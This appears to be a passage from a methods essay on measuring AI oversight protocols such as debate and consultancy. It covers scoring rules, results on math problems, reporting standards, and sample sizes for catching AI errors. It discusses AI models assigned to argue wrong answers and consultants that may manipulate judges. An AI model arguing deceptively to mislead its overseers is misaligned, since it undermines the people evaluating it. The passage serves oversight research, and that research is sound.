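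Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also reject judge accuracy because it lacks a fair baseline. A judge working alone has less information than one who hears a debate, so almost any advice can look like good oversight. Assigned consultancy is too weak a comparison, and results for open consultancy depend on how honest today's models are. The agent score difference requires no assumption about how often the AI lies. It can also score a judge who gets no advice, by treating the AI as if it were rewarded for agreeing with the judge's existing opinion.

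The researchers demonstrated the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and five stronger AI set-ups argued, two of them with a calculator. The researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite scores when a probability is zero. With this change, the formula simplifies to 2(p_right − p_wrong), which ranges from −2 to 2.

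| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average gap between p_right and p_wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| No advice | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

If a judge gives only probabilities of 0 or 100%, the average gap is R + W − 100 points, so the measure ranks protocols the same way balanced accuracy does. But its design tests a right and a wrong answer to the same question, while in studies of natural errors R and W come from different questions.

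Debate's lead over no advice is small for an experiment with 100 questions. The drop in the consultancy results is much larger. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the consultant left the judge open to manipulation, but the consultants also had different instructions from the AIs that wrote a single argument, so the questioning may not be the only cause.

The measure requires researchers to assign the errors, so its results hold only if a model told to lie argues like one that lies or errs on its own. The measure is also an average, so a protocol could score well even if it rewards a dangerous lie on one question in a hundred. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at a protocol's worst scores.

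Because the score difference ignores s, it also can't show whether the judge's verdicts are better than accepting every answer. The paper's second measure, the expected judge score, addresses this by weighting the two runs by how often the AI would choose each side, as estimated from the reward. With the paper's settings, an AI facing a score difference of 1.4 would tell the truth 80% of the time, and one facing 0.3 would do so 57% of the time. The share of wrong answers then depends on the protocol, which makes sense for training. But the calculation leaves out honest mistakes, where the AI doesn't know which answer is true.

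### A proposed minimum

The following list is a proposal, based on the problems in the experiments above. It isn't an established standard.

- The share of wrong answers and how it arose. A coin toss, a rule that screens out easy questions and a model's ordinary performance can all produce the same figure.
- Whether the errors are assigned or natural. If they are assigned, the study should also record what the AI would have answered by itself. Medical researchers sometimes mix the two. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a trial whose plan allowed archived and artificial samples for infections that were rare among the patients. An oversight study could add assigned errors in the same way, provided it reports W for each kind.
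- The AI's confidence on the items it got wrong, as a distribution and not just an average. This is the nearest equivalent of STARD's item on severity.
- Every filter and exclusion, with the number of right and wrong cases it removed. Elasky and colleagues do part of this. They state that they drew 1,000 programming problems, lost 24 to timeouts and compared protocols only on questions with valid results in each. Medicine's record is mixed. According to *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, 34 of 51 studies of people reading medical images selected their cases by extra criteria, such as difficulty, and only 18 of the 34 said explicitly how.
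- R and W, with counts and confidence intervals. If there are more than two options, the study should also say how often judges rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose another wrong one.
- Results for three baselines: accepting every answer, open consultancy and the judge working alone. Recchia and colleagues point out that even open consultancy without any training to persuade is hard to beat reliably.
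- What the researchers told judges about the AI's reliability, and whether judges found out if they had been right.
- Item-level data, with one row for each judgement. Each row should identify the item and the judge and give the AI's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the verdict.

Item-level data is probably the most valuable entry, because readers can use it to calculate many of the other entries. This also helps when a study omits some entries, which is common with long lists. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Bossuyt and colleagues acknowledge that studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items after the original 2003 version of STARD.

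### How many wrong answers a study needs

A standard formula gives the number of wrong items needed to estimate W to within a margin L:

number of wrong items = 1.96² × W(1 − W) / L².

The factor 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. Assuming a W of 50% is safe because that value needs the most items. For a margin of ten percentage points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 wrong items. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, explain that researchers should then divide by the prevalence, because only some of the cases in an ordinary sample are the kind they need. If the AI is wrong 12% of the time, the study needs 96 / 0.12, or 800, items in total.

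| Share of wrong answers | Items needed for W within 10 points |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,920 |
| 12% | 800 |
| 16% | 600 |
| 29% | 331 |
| 50% | 192 |

Halving the margin to five points quadruples these numbers. Measuring W separately for confident and hesitant errors takes 96 of each at the ten-point margin. If two protocols are each tested on a different set of 96 wrong items, the margin on the difference in W is 14 points. Testing both protocols on the same items usually reduces that margin.

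The usual formula for the confidence interval also becomes unreliable with far fewer wrong items. If a judge catches 12 errors out of 12, the formula gives 100% with no margin of error, while Wilson's method, which Einhauser and colleagues used, gives a range of 76% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred items.

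Researchers can save a lot of judging by oversampling the wrong answers. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 120 wrong. The researchers have the answer key, so they can pick 96 wrong answers and 96 right ones at random and show judges only those 192. If R turns out to be 90% and W 50%, the raw score is 70%. Weighting each kind by its true share gives

0.88 × 90 + 0.12 × 50 = 85.2%.

Einhauser and colleagues did much the same. They tested nearly all the samples that had come up positive in their survey and about one in nine of the others, then weighted the results to match all 4,185 participants.

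Using fewer judgements makes the overall score less precise. Its margin of error is about five points with these 192 judgements, compared with 2.5 points with 800 ordinary ones, because so much weight falls on only 96 right answers. Increasing the right answers to 300 while keeping the 96 wrong ones reduces the margin to about three points.

### Many judgements of one mistake

These calculations assume that the wrong items are independent. A study can't reach 96 independent items by asking eight people about each of 12 mistakes, because a mistake that fools one person will probably fool others.

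*GYROval* (2026) gives the usual correction, the design effect, which the statistician Kish introduced:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

Here n is the number of judgements per item, and ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same item. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgements. In the second experiment of Recchia and colleagues, 106 people judged the same 12 errors, which makes 1,272 judgements. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 32.5, and the judgements would be equivalent to about 39 independent ones. Adding more people could not raise that number above 40. If everyone always agreed about each item, the judgements would be equivalent to 12 independent ones.

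The same applies to repeated runs of an AI judge on one item. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that treating such runs as independent makes the standard error too small. Questions about the same story are also related, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate clustered standard errors that allow for this. However, *GYROval* notes that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, and 12 mistakes provide only 12.

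### Unknown future errors

Nobody knows how often future AI systems will be wrong, so a study should publish R and W, which let readers try any value of s. The kinds of errors those systems will make are also unknown, which is harder to deal with. Publishing W for each kind of error helps a little. If judges catch 70% of hesitant errors and 20% of confident ones, W will be at least 20% for any future mixture of the two, as long as judges treat each kind as they did before. But judges could catch a new kind of error even less often, and Fiedler's results suggest that changing the model can be enough to produce a new kind.

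### Does oversampling change the judges?

People who see a wrong answer half the time may become more watchful than they would be in practice. Adding extra cancers to a set of breast scans creates the same problem. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* accepts that the extra cancers may have made readers more vigilant, but defends the comparisons between conditions because each had the same mix of cases. That supports the ranking at that mix but doesn't guarantee it at a natural one, because a lower error rate could raise judges' trust more in consultancy than in debate, where they always hear both sides.

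One possible remedy is to tell judges what share of the answers are wrong. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers knew that about half the cases were malignant, which reduced the risk that they would apply a threshold suited to some other rate. But judges who know that half the answers are wrong will set their threshold to suit that rate, so W may be too high for an AI that is usually right.

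Session length also matters. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reanalysed six studies with extra positive cases. In the three with the longest sessions (60 to 100 images), readers missed more positive cases or raised fewer false alarms as the session went on. Short sessions and a random case order would limit these changes.

An AI judge that starts each case afresh, with the same instructions, cannot notice the mix of right and wrong answers, so researchers can oversample wrong answers freely. With human judges, researchers could check whether oversampling changes the results by giving a second group the natural mix. If 12% of answers are wrong, 400 judgements in that group would include 48 wrong answers, enough to reveal a drop in W of about 17 points or more. Adding the 192 oversampled judgements brings the total to 592, not far below the 800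 that an ordinary sample needs, so the ordinary sample may be the better choice at that error rate. At 5%, an ordinary sample needs 1,920 judgements, which makes oversampling much more attractive, but the same check would take 960.
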